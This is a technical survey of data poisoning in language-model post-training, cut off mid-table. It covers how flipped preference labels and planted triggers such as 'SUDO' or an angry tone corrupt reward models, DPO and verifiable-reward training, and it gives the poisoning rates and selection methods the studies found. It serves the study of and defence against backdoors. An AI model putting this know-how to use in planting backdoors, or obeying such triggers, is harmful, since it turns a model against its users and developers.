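# Data poisoning in language-model post-training and the robustness of black-box optimisation

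## Post-training, preference data and poisoning

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it linguistic competence and most of its knowledge. Developers then apply post-training, which adapts the model to follow instructions, specialise in particular tasks and behave helpfully (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025). Much of the post-training data records human judgements about what counts as a good answer. Anyone who can corrupt those judgements has some chance of changing what the model does for everyone else who uses it.

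Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change the trained model. Developers can respond by filtering the data, testing the finished model, or choosing a training method that lets the model learn very little from any single example, so that each corrupted example has little effect.

### How preferences train a model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to produce similar ones. People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, so the next stage uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, if the prompt asks how to get coffee out of a wool jumper, an annotator would presumably choose a response that suggests cold water and mild soap over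 one that suggests bleach.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs indirectly. The developer first trains a separate model, called a reward model, to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The reward model can then score responses that no human has read. Next, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Several algorithms can do this last step. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a simple one called Best-of-N, generating 32 responses to each prompt and training the language model on the one with the highest score.

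Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers often combine the methods, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual components of modern post-training.

### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

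The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that separates availability poisoning from targeted and backdoor poisoning. An availability attack lowers the model's overall performance, and the developer's ordinary tests should show the drop.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase that no ordinary user would type. The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so ordinary evaluations can miss the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In their largest experiments, they planted a "denial of service" backdoor, which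 makes the model write gibberish when the trigger appears and coherent text otherwise.

Other attacks need no trigger and still leave the model's general ability intact. Baumgärtner's attacker wants the model to mention a chosen entity, such as Pfizer or Coca Cola, more often and either favourably or unfavourably. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented facts, some about a fictional animal called a wag. In the version that gave the attacker the most control, with 10% of 2,000 training examples poisoned, the model picked the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, too small a change to alert a developer who checked only that test.

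### Who can insert data

Paid annotators are the most obvious route for poisoning preference data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but they add that how practical this is has been studied less than how practical it is to tamper with the public web. An annotator who only compares responses controls just the label.

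Contributors to public datasets can have more freedom, because an attacker who adds pairs to one may write the prompt, both responses and the label. Developers commonly reuse published preference data because it is expensive to collect. One of the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, Stanford Human Preferences, derives its labels from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. In principle, an attacker could have influenced those labels by voting from a group of Reddit accounts, without editing the dataset itself.

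Chatbot providers also collect ratings from ordinary users and train on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the April 25, 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users excessively. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes may each have played a part, and that together they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). As far as is known, nobody had attacked the system, but the episode shows that user ratings do reach the training of a widely used model.

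Hillel and colleagues showed that a user who can only upvote or downvote answers can still get a model to write the attacker's training examples. Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. NIST's taxonomy includes attackers who can alter samples but have no control over their labels. The rating user has roughly the opposite limitation, controlling the ratings but not the answers, and the coin flip largely overcomes it.

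### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do. The one used here assumes that the attacker knows the training method, its settings, the starting model and the clean data. NIST calls this a white-box attack and explains that such a strong assumption is used to test a system against the worst case. Defences that work only while the attacker is unaware of them tend not to work for long.

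The assumption about power is narrower. The attacker can alter m out of s examples or votes, in any way the format allows. A vote records which of two candidate models is better according to one user or one example. The attacker can't directly edit the training code or the model's parameters, which NIST treats as separate capabilities. The number m is the poison count, and m/s is the poisoning rate. If training collects votes in rounds, m is the number of votes the attacker can alter in each round.

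Published poisoning rates need some care, because many attacks add examples instead of altering existing ones. If an attacker adds 100 pairs to 1,000 clean ones, the added pairs equal 10% of the original dataset, but m/s is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The difference hardly matters at low rates.

The word "black-box" is also easy to misread. In security writing, including NIST's, the attacker in a black-box attack knows little about the system. Black-box optimisation is a way of training and implies nothing about the attacker's knowledge. The attacker considered here has full knowledge even when the optimiser is black-box.

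### A fixed count and a fixed rate

Suppose an attacker can place 100 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 10,000, a poisoning rate of 1%. The developer then expands the dataset to 1,000,000 pairs. If the attacker still has 100 pairs, the rate falls to 0.01%, but if the attacker still has 1% of the data, the count rises to 10,000. Collecting more data might therefore make the model safer against an attacker with a fixed number of pairs but not against one with a fixed share of the dataset.

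Whether to assume a fixed count or a fixed rate of poisoned data depends on how the attacker gets in. A count suits a single corrupt contractor who labels a hundred pairs a week. A rate is more natural when the attacker's presence grows with the system, for instance if bots make up a steady 1% of the users who rate answers. Baumgärtner's attacks used between 1 and 5% of the original data, with 3,500 poisoned pairs making up 1% of one dataset and 2,000 making up 4.6% of a smaller one. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many samples an attacker must supply to force a chosen behaviour on a model trained with RLHF or DPO.

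Evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples can remain effective as datasets grow. They pretrained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The same 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish backdoor at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were too few. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

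These experiments cover pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with fairly simple backdoors. It seems reasonable to assume the result also holds for RLHF and DPO, since those methods also train by gradients, but Souly et al. did not test this.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a given test case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly s/n poisoned examples in a dataset of s examples. With n equal to 100, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 10,000 in a dataset of a million, up to a constant factor. For a given n, the limit is therefore a fixed fraction of the dataset.

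This doesn't contradict Souly's finding, because the conjecture limits the best possible defence and Souly's models had none. If both are right, ordinary training on large datasets tolerates much less poisoning than the conjecture allows, and a better method could in principle tolerate more. The useful measure of any such method is how the tolerable m grows with s.

### Directions and measurements

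Nearly all post-training uses gradients. A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and the Llama model just mentioned has 8 billion of them. For each training example, the software computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. The result is the gradient, a direction in a space with 8 billion dimensions. The software averages the directions from a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step along the average, and repeats.

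Each example contributes its own direction, and whoever writes the example influences that direction. In a batch of 32, the size that Souly's team used for fine-tuning, one poisoned example supplies 1/32 of the average. The other 31 examples may do little to cancel its contribution. They don't contain the trigger, so they barely change how the model responds to the trigger. This is a plausible but unestablished explanation of why clean data dilute a backdoor so poorly. Souly and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. They had noticed that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into each batch, which means fewer such steps for the same number of examples.

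The coin-flip attack also relies on gradients. If the model already gives the false answer every time, upvoting it teaches the model almost nothing, so Hillel and colleagues chose prompts on which the model was undecided. On those prompts, an upvote still pushes the parameters towards the answer they wanted.

Black-box optimisation improves a model without using gradients. The optimiser alters some parameters, for instance by a random amount, and measures how well the altered model performs. A comparison-based optimiser uses only which candidate did better, not by how much. Because it computes no gradient from the text of a training example, a poisoned example can affect the model only by helping to change which candidate wins.

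Suppose 1,000 users each vote between the current model and an altered one, and the altered model wins by 540 votes to 460. If an attacker switches 20 of the winning votes, the altered model still wins by 520 to 480, and the optimiser continues with exactly the same parameters as it would have without the attack. Under gradient training, those 20 corrupted examples would have moved the parameters at least slightly. But if the honest result was 505 to 495, switching 6 votes is enough to make the current model win.

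Black-box methods learn slowly for the computation they use, because comparing two models over a whole dataset produces only one result, while a gradient from a handful of examples gives an adjustment for every parameter. Developers have therefore had good reason to prefer gradients.

### The claim made for BBoxER

Labiad and colleagues introduced BBoxER (Black-Box Evolutionary Retrofitting), a comparison-based method for post-training language models, in July 2025 and revised their paper in June 2026. They claim a theoretical guarantee that the method resists data poisoning.

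The argument starts from the choice sequence, the list of comparison outcomes over all rounds, which is all the optimiser learns from the data. If the attacker's altered votes leave every outcome unchanged, the final model is identical to the one honest votes would have produced. With many independent voters, even a contest between two equally good candidates seldom ends within a few votes of a tie. An attacker who controls only a few votes should therefore usually fail to change any outcome, provided there aren't too many rounds. The guarantee covers the probability that the model changes, but not how bad the changed model would be.

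Labiad and colleagues also stress that the choice sequence is short. A comparison with two possible answers passes one bit from the data to the model, so a few hundred comparisons pass a few hundred bits, far too little to store a dataset. This limit does not by itself explain the resistance to poisoning, because a single user who decided every comparison would control the whole sequence even if it were short.

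## How poisoned preference pairs corrupt RLHF

An attack that poisons preference pairs succeeds only if the pairs distort the reward model's scores and the distorted scores then change what the language model writes. Researchers have distorted the scores by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, but the language model's output has often proved harder to change.

### The pull of one flipped pair

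Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Let d be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The formula gives the probability that an annotator would make this choice as

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95.3%. Training tries to minimise the loss

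L = −log σ(d),

which is small when the chosen response already scores much higher and large when it scores lower. The gradient of this loss with respect to the reward model's parameters is

∇L = −σ(−d) × (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected),

where r_chosen and r_rejected are the two scores. The bracket is the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−d) is the pair's weight, which sets how hard the pair pulls in that direction. It equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite label. The weight is therefore close to 0 when the scores agree strongly with the label, and it approaches 1 as they contradict it.

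Suppose the reward model scores the cold-water answer to the question about the wool jumper 3 points above the bleach answer. With the correct label, the pair has d = 3 and a weight of 0.047. If an attacker flips the label, d becomes −3 and the weight becomes 0.953, about 20 times as large. For a clean difference of d, this ratio is exactly e^d, which is about 7 when d = 2 and about 148 when d = 5.

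This weighting makes sense for honest data because it concentrates training on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. But it gives a deliberately false label as much weight as a correct one when the reward model disagrees with both equally.

Fortunately for the developer, a 20-to-1 pull doesn't mean that one false label in 20 reverses the ranking. As flipped pairs drag the difference down, the clean pairs regain weight. If a fraction p of otherwise identical pairs have flipped labels, the two sides balance when

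(1 − p) σ(−d) = p σ(d), which gives d = log((1 − p)/p).

With 5% of the labels flipped, the reward gap settles at d = 2.94, so the reward model still scores the better answer well above the worse one. The order reverses only if more than half of the labels are flipped. Averaging therefore protects the reward model quite well, as long as the clean and flipped pairs concern the same thing.

### Why a trigger defeats averaging

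An attacker can add a trigger to the prompts in the flipped pairs so that almost no clean pairs contradict them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses. They appended the word "SUDO" to the prompts in a small share of the pairs and swapped the labels on those pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, they altered 212 pairs out of about 42,500. These made up almost all the pairs with "SUDO" in the prompt, so p in the formula above is close to 1 for such prompts.

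Clean pairs still indirectly influence the scores on triggered prompts, because the same parameters score prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained only on clean data treats "SUDO" as noise and ranks responses as usual. The poisoned pairs have to overcome this ranking, and the weighting helps them do so. Where clean training has scored the harmless response far above the harmful one, the flipped label contradicts the scores, so the pair's weight is near 1. The reward model can learn to reverse its scores when the trigger is present, which lets it fit the poisoned pairs without fitting the clean ones any less well.

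Rando and Tramèr built reward models from Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each reward model scored the harmless response higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
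| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning barely changes the reward model's accuracy when the trigger is absent. With the trigger, a 7B model that reversed all its clean judgements would score about 27%. At 5% poisoning, the reversal is nearly complete. At 0.5%, it is only partial, and the reward model is wrong slightly more than half the time. This difference matters later, when the reward model's scores are used to train another model.

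Rando and Tramèr found no reliable advantage in flipping the pairs that a clean reward model ranks most confidently, even though those pairs start with the greatest weight in the gradient. At 0.5% poisoning, flipping them did less damage than flipping random pairs, leaving accuracy at 49.1%, compared with 42.5% for random pairs. At 3%, it did more damage, reducing accuracy to 29.0%, compared with 38.2%. A likely reason is that a pair's weight measures its influence at one moment and shrinks as the reward model learns the pair.

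### Features that honest labels barely address

Instead of using a trigger, the attacker can keep the poisoned labels from being averaged out by picking a feature of the responses about which the honest labels provide little evidence.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost users more because commercial providers commonly charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. They used LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, and a dataset of 330,000 preference pairs labelled for harmlessness. They flipped 5% of the labels, selecting pairs in which the rejected response was much longer but a clean reward model gave the two responses similar safety scores.

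Under the Bradley-Terry model, those pairs have a score difference near 0, so flipping one leaves its weight near 0.5. A flagrantly false label would affect training more strongly, but the attacker forgoes that effect to leave the model's safety behaviour mostly unchanged. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement for similar scores, the answers grew longer still, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 16.7%, compared with 7.4% under clean training.

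Poisoning changed the reward model surprisingly little. The clean one scored the longer response higher on 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one on 50.2%, so poisoning removed a mild bias towards short responses without creating much of one towards long ones. Yet the language model's average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and its answers were longer than the cleanly trained model's on 73.1% of prompts. When the flipped pairs were instead chosen at random from those with a longer rejected response, that figure was 57.1%. The same selection method also worked for style. A model poisoned to favour exclamation marks used them in 76.3% of its responses, up from 1.7% before poisoning.

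Wang's team then tried a backdoor that makes answers longer only when a question begins with "How". Unlike "SUDO", this trigger is common in clean data, so clean pairs containing it could counteract the poisoned ones. Such questions made up somewhat less than a quarter of the dataset, which means the attackers flipped more than a fifth of the pairs containing the trigger. The reward model favoured the longer response on 64.8% of the "How" pairs, up from 32.9%, while its preferences on other pairs barely changed. The effect was less specific in the language model, whose answers were longer than the clean model's on 70.2% of "How" questions but also on 54.4% of the others.

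Baumgärtner and colleagues exploited a rarer feature, the name of an entity that the attacker wants to promote or disparage. Few clean pairs in a general dataset mention Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, so the reward model learns about responses that name them mostly from the poisoned pairs. The name works much like a trigger, except that it appears in the response instead of the prompt. Some of the poisoned pairs also pair a favourable mention with an unfavourable one, to teach the reward model the sentiment as well as the name.

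For one of the two datasets, clean reward models scored a response with a favourable mention above the response that humans had originally chosen in 30.5% of cases. Poisoning raised this to 95.2%, even though the attackers had paired their own responses only with ones that humans had rejected. The reward model extended the pattern to the chosen responses, while its accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72%.

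### How the error reaches the language model

For the reinforcement learning stage, developers have often used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ignoring some technical details, it tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the language model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of the stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained without this penalty tends to end up producing nonsense.

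If training solved this problem perfectly, the probability of each response would be proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). A reward advantage of 3β would multiply one response's odds relative to another by e³, or about 20. With that advantage, a harmful response that began with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to only about 1 in 500. So a corrupted reward model has to favour the attacker's response by a wide margin, and the language model must already have some chance of producing it.

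Real training is more restrictive still, because the algorithm can reward only the responses that the language model generates. A harmful response that never appears in the samples can't be rewarded, however highly the reward model would have scored it. An attacker who controls preference labels has no direct control over these samples.

The dependence is easy to calculate for best-of-N. Suppose there are 32 samples per prompt, each mentions the target with probability q, and the reward model picks a response that mentions it whenever one exists. It then picks such a response with probability 1 − (1 − q)^32, which is about 3% when q is 0.1%, 27% when q is 1%, and 82% when q is 5.3%. Training on the selected responses raises q for the next round. Very few rounds of selection can therefore make a rare response the usual one, provided it isn't too rare at the start.

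Baumgärtner's results roughly fit this pattern. The experiments used Google's FLAN-T5 models from 2022, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model. Over three rounds of Best-of-N, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, entity and sentiment. In 10 of the 12 positive campaigns, at least 95% of the final top-ranked responses mentioned the entity favourably. Negative campaigns were harder, and in five of them at most 3% of the final responses contained the intended mention.

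In the same study, the attack worked in every case where the language model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. Success also nearly always required the reward model to score the poisoned response above the originally chosen one at least 82.8% of the time. These figures are observations from 24 cases, not general constants, but they show that the two stages depend on each other. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rerank responses from the poisoned language model, it selected few promotional responses until these were the majority.

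Rando and Tramèr found it much harder to corrupt the language model through PPO than to corrupt the reward model. They trained language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters against the corrupted 7B reward models, then tested them on 224 prompts with and without "SUDO". A clean reward model scored the harmfulness of the answers. The backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. At lower rates, the language models stayed safe after the standard training run, even with the trigger. The attacker needed about ten times as much poison to affect the language model as to push the reward model below 50% accuracy. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as harmless as before.

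Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already copes with annotators who often disagree. This doesn't fit their own results very well, because the reward model, which learns from those annotators, was the part that poisoning corrupted most easily.

A combination of other causes seems more plausible. At low poisoning rates, the reward model's reversal is partial and less confident than at higher rates, so PPO gets a weak signal. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the preference data's prompts during reinforcement learning, so at a poisoning rate of 3% only about 3% of training prompts contained the trigger. The reward model encouraged harmless answers on all the others, and the language model could generalise this behaviour to triggered prompts. If the developer had used fresh prompts for this stage, the trigger might never have appeared.

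Two of their variations support this account. Doubling the length of PPO training made the attack work at 3%, although less strongly than a single pass at 5%. Restricting the poison to conversations about murder also made the attack work at 3%, mostly for requests on that topic. The 5% threshold is therefore specific to one training recipe and one ambitious goal, a backdoor that works on any harmful request. Because they never varied the size of the dataset, it is also unclear whether the number of poisoned pairs (about 2,100 at 5%) matters more than their share of the data.

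### What newer models show

The experiments with Llama 2, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 are dated, because models in this field are replaced after about a year. Later studies find the same weakness in newer models but revise the estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, tried to plant a backdoor triggered by an angry tone instead of a fixed word. A fixed trigger such as "SUDO" at the end of a prompt is easy to search for and unlikely to come from an ordinary user. They generated several thousand angry sentences with GPT-4.1, selected a varied, representative subset, and attached these to requests for help with violence in the poisoned pairs. They wanted the poisoned model to comply with violent requests made in an angry tone, even when the angry wording had not appeared in training.

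Most of the experiments used DPO. With 1% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent prompts with unseen angry wording. A model poisoned with "SUDO" did so on 47.8% of the same prompts. The new attack produced harmful answers on 23.7% of normal inputs. At 10% poisoning, its rate for unseen angry wording reached 85.6%. The trigger here is a range of possible inputs, which the attacker covers with varied examples. Honest pairs that combine anger with violent requests are presumably scarce, so the poison still supplies most of the training examples for such inputs.

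The attack also worked against PPO with a reward model, though it was somewhat weaker. At 1% poisoning, the rate for unseen angry wording was 57.3% for Gemma-2B and 65.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, against 42.0% and 43.7% for the models poisoned with "SUDO". These comparisons matter more than the raw rates, since angry messages seem to draw some harmful answers even from models that never trained on angry messages.

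In the same tests, using PPO, 1% poisoning and the plain word "SUDO" as the trigger, Dutta's team got harmful answers from both models on about 62% of triggered prompts, compared with 23 or 24% on normal inputs. Rando and Tramèr had seen no working backdoor at 1% poisoning. The newer attack was probably easier because it targeted only violent requests, and the tests also used smaller models and a different measure of harm. Even so, a developer can't treat poisoning below the 5% threshold as safe.

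In the most informative recent test, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the stages of training by poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data, the preference data, or both. They tested Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their fine-tuning set contained 4,500 examples of refusals. Changing 90 of these (2%) to show compliance when a trigger was present was enough to make over 90% of triggered harmful requests succeed before RLHF began.

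PPO with a clean reward model then drove the success rate close to zero at every model size. Poisoning only the reward model's data also failed. In the smallest Qwen3 model, even poisoning 5% of that data produced no meaningful backdoor after PPO. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived. They call this the single-attacker illusion, because a developer who tested each stage separately would conclude that neither was vulnerable.

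The interaction makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the language model produce harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewards them. If only the reward model is poisoned, a language model just trained on thousands of refusals may hardly ever generate harmful answers to be rewarded. PPO trains the harmful answers away if only the fine-tuning data is poisoned. Baumgärtner's two thresholds correspond to these two conditions.

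This also complicates the older results, in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned their language models on the poisoned responses too, and Baumgärtner's attacker poisoned both stages. Rando and Tramèr report that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but Sanderson's failure with Qwen3 suggests that this doesn't hold for every model and training recipe. In practice, attackers who poison only the preference data may still reach both stages, since developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses from a preference dataset.

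### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from a kind of training that needs no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, for instance by comparing the final answer with a stored solution or by running code against tests. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

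A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is robust to preference poisoning under their threat model, because it has no preference labels to flip. But an attacker may still be able to corrupt the stored answers or the prompts.

A false answer has no effect here unless at least one of the model's sampled responses matches it, whereas a flipped preference pair under Bradley-Terry has the most effect when the reward model is most confident that the label is false. If one of eight responses matches the false answer, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get −0.38. If none matches, all eight get zero reward and zero advantage. In general, if a fraction q of the responses match, their combined advantage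 divided by the group size is √(q(1 − q)), which is zero when none match and highest when half do.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use this property to distinguish active false labels, which the model can generate, from inactive ones, which it can't. Active labels steer the model towards wrong answers, while inactive ones mainly waste training effort, though enough of them can still substantially reduce the gains from training. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were inactive noise, but only to 36.1% when half were.

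Researchers disagree about how much damage wrong answers do overall. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that results remained good with 60% of the labels randomly altered. With 90% altered, about 120 correct labels remained, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced by the model's own most frequent mistake. These false labels were designed to affect training. A Llama model in the same study fitted the wrong mathematics answers almost as readily as the right ones, so the tolerance may come more from Qwen than from the training method.

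Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the stronger claims of robustness, including reports that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. They rechecked one dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct, often mislabelled because the stored solution listed only one of several valid answers. They removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than after clean training, and no better than if it had been rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

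They found a smaller loss at low noise rates. It was 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong, compared with 9.8% when all of them were. At 50% noise, several modified versions of GRPO, some designed to correct for noisy rewards, did no better than the standard version. Naturally occurring errors also lowered performance. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version scored 5 to 12% lower.

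Researchers disagree partly because they use different baselines. A model can score several points below one trained on clean data and still improve on its starting point, so one researcher may call the method robust while another calls the noise destructive. For data poisoning, the more important limitation is that all four studies examine errors spread across ordinary problems. An attacker who corrupted 1% of the answers this way would probably achieve little. Yang's team found that accuracy on mislabelled problems at first rises along with accuracy on clean ones, because what the model learns from the correct labels carries over.

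*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tied the poison to a trigger instead. The study added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data, to GRPO training sets for mathematics, science and programming, and did not change the checking program. On the poisoned prompts, a harmful response could earn the reward while a refusal lost it. After training on the mathematics set, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters complied with 64 to 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The same models trained only on clean data complied with 11 to 26%.

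The models' mathematics scores and their safety without the trigger were close to those of the cleanly trained versions. The checker worked correctly throughout, since it was testing only whether the final answer was right. Guo and colleagues report that 200 prompts are enough regardless of the dataset's size. That would match the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning, although Guo's main experiments used between 8,000 and 13,000 clean examples, a much narrower range than Souly's.

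## How poisoned preference pairs corrupt DPO

In RLHF, the language model learns only from responses that it generates itself, which sometimes stops a poisoned reward model from having much effect. DPO instead trains the language model on the responses in the preference pairs, so an attacker who writes or relabels a pair directly influences the probabilities the model learns.

### The implicit reward

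DPO starts from the result given earlier for RLHF, that perfect training would make the probability of each response proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Solving that for the reward gives

reward = β × log(π(response) / π₀(response)) + a constant for each prompt.

Researchers call the first term the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels and the difference becomes

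d = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))].

DPO then minimises the same loss as a reward model, L = −log σ(d). Its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−d) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)).

The bracket is now a direction in the language model's own parameters, and moving along it makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected text. The weight σ(−d) works as it does in a reward model, so once the model has learned a clear preference, a flipped label can get 20 times the weight of a correct one.

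When training starts, π equals π₀, so d is 0 and σ(−d) is 1/2 for every pair, even a pair containing a response that the model would write once in a million attempts. PPO would probably never sample that response and so never reward it, whereas DPO trains on it every time the pair comes up.

In RLHF, β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. In DPO, it sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given implicit reward, so a lower β lets the same labels move the model further. For the implicit rewards of two responses to differ by 3, their log ratios must differ by 30 when β is 0.1, but by only 6 when β is 0.5.

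The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. Training can increase this difference by making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. A flipped pair that labels a refusal as rejected may therefore make the refusal rare without making the attacker's preferred response common.

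### Label noise on a single comparison

Suppose many annotators judge the same two responses, and a share η of the labels are flipped. The average loss is

(1 − η) × (−log σ(d)) + η × (−log σ(−d)),

which is smallest when σ(d) = 1 − η, or d = ln((1 − η)/η). This is the balance point already found for reward models, but here d translates into changes in the language model's probabilities. The table gives the difference between the two log ratios in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

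| Share of labels flipped | d at the minimum | Nats at β = 0.1 | Nats at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 69 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −4.6 | −46 | −9.2 |

With 1% of the labels flipped and β at 0.1, training would still multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by e^46, or about 10^20. A factor this large can come from modest changes to each token, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses are 100 tokens long and the change is spread evenly over all their tokens, each token of the better response becomes about 26% more likely and each token of the worse one about 21% less likely.

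If no labels are flipped, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as d grows. A little label noise on a comparison therefore limits how far DPO pushes the two responses apart.

The last row describes an attacker who uses a trigger. If 99% of the pairs that contain the trigger are poisoned, the minimum lies 46 nats on the wrong side. As with a reward model, the clean pairs can't offset the poisoned ones when so few of them contain the trigger.

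Real preference datasets are more vulnerable to flipped labels than this calculation implies, because most comparisons appear only once. A flipped pair then has no correctly labelled copy to counteract it, and the model can fit the false label as closely as training time allows. Only what the model has learned from similar pairs works against the false label. Training also usually stops after a few passes over the data, well before reaching any of these minima, so the harm depends partly on the number of passes.

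### Choosing which pairs to flip

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, looked for the pairs that do the most damage when flipped. They used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, and three models with around 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

They first train a model with DPO on the clean data, then use it to calculate d for every pair and rank the pairs from highest to lowest d. The attacker takes the top pairs, where the clean model agrees most strongly with the human label, flips their labels and adds a trigger to their prompts. The victim then trains a fresh model on the altered dataset.

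GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 after two and five passes over the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
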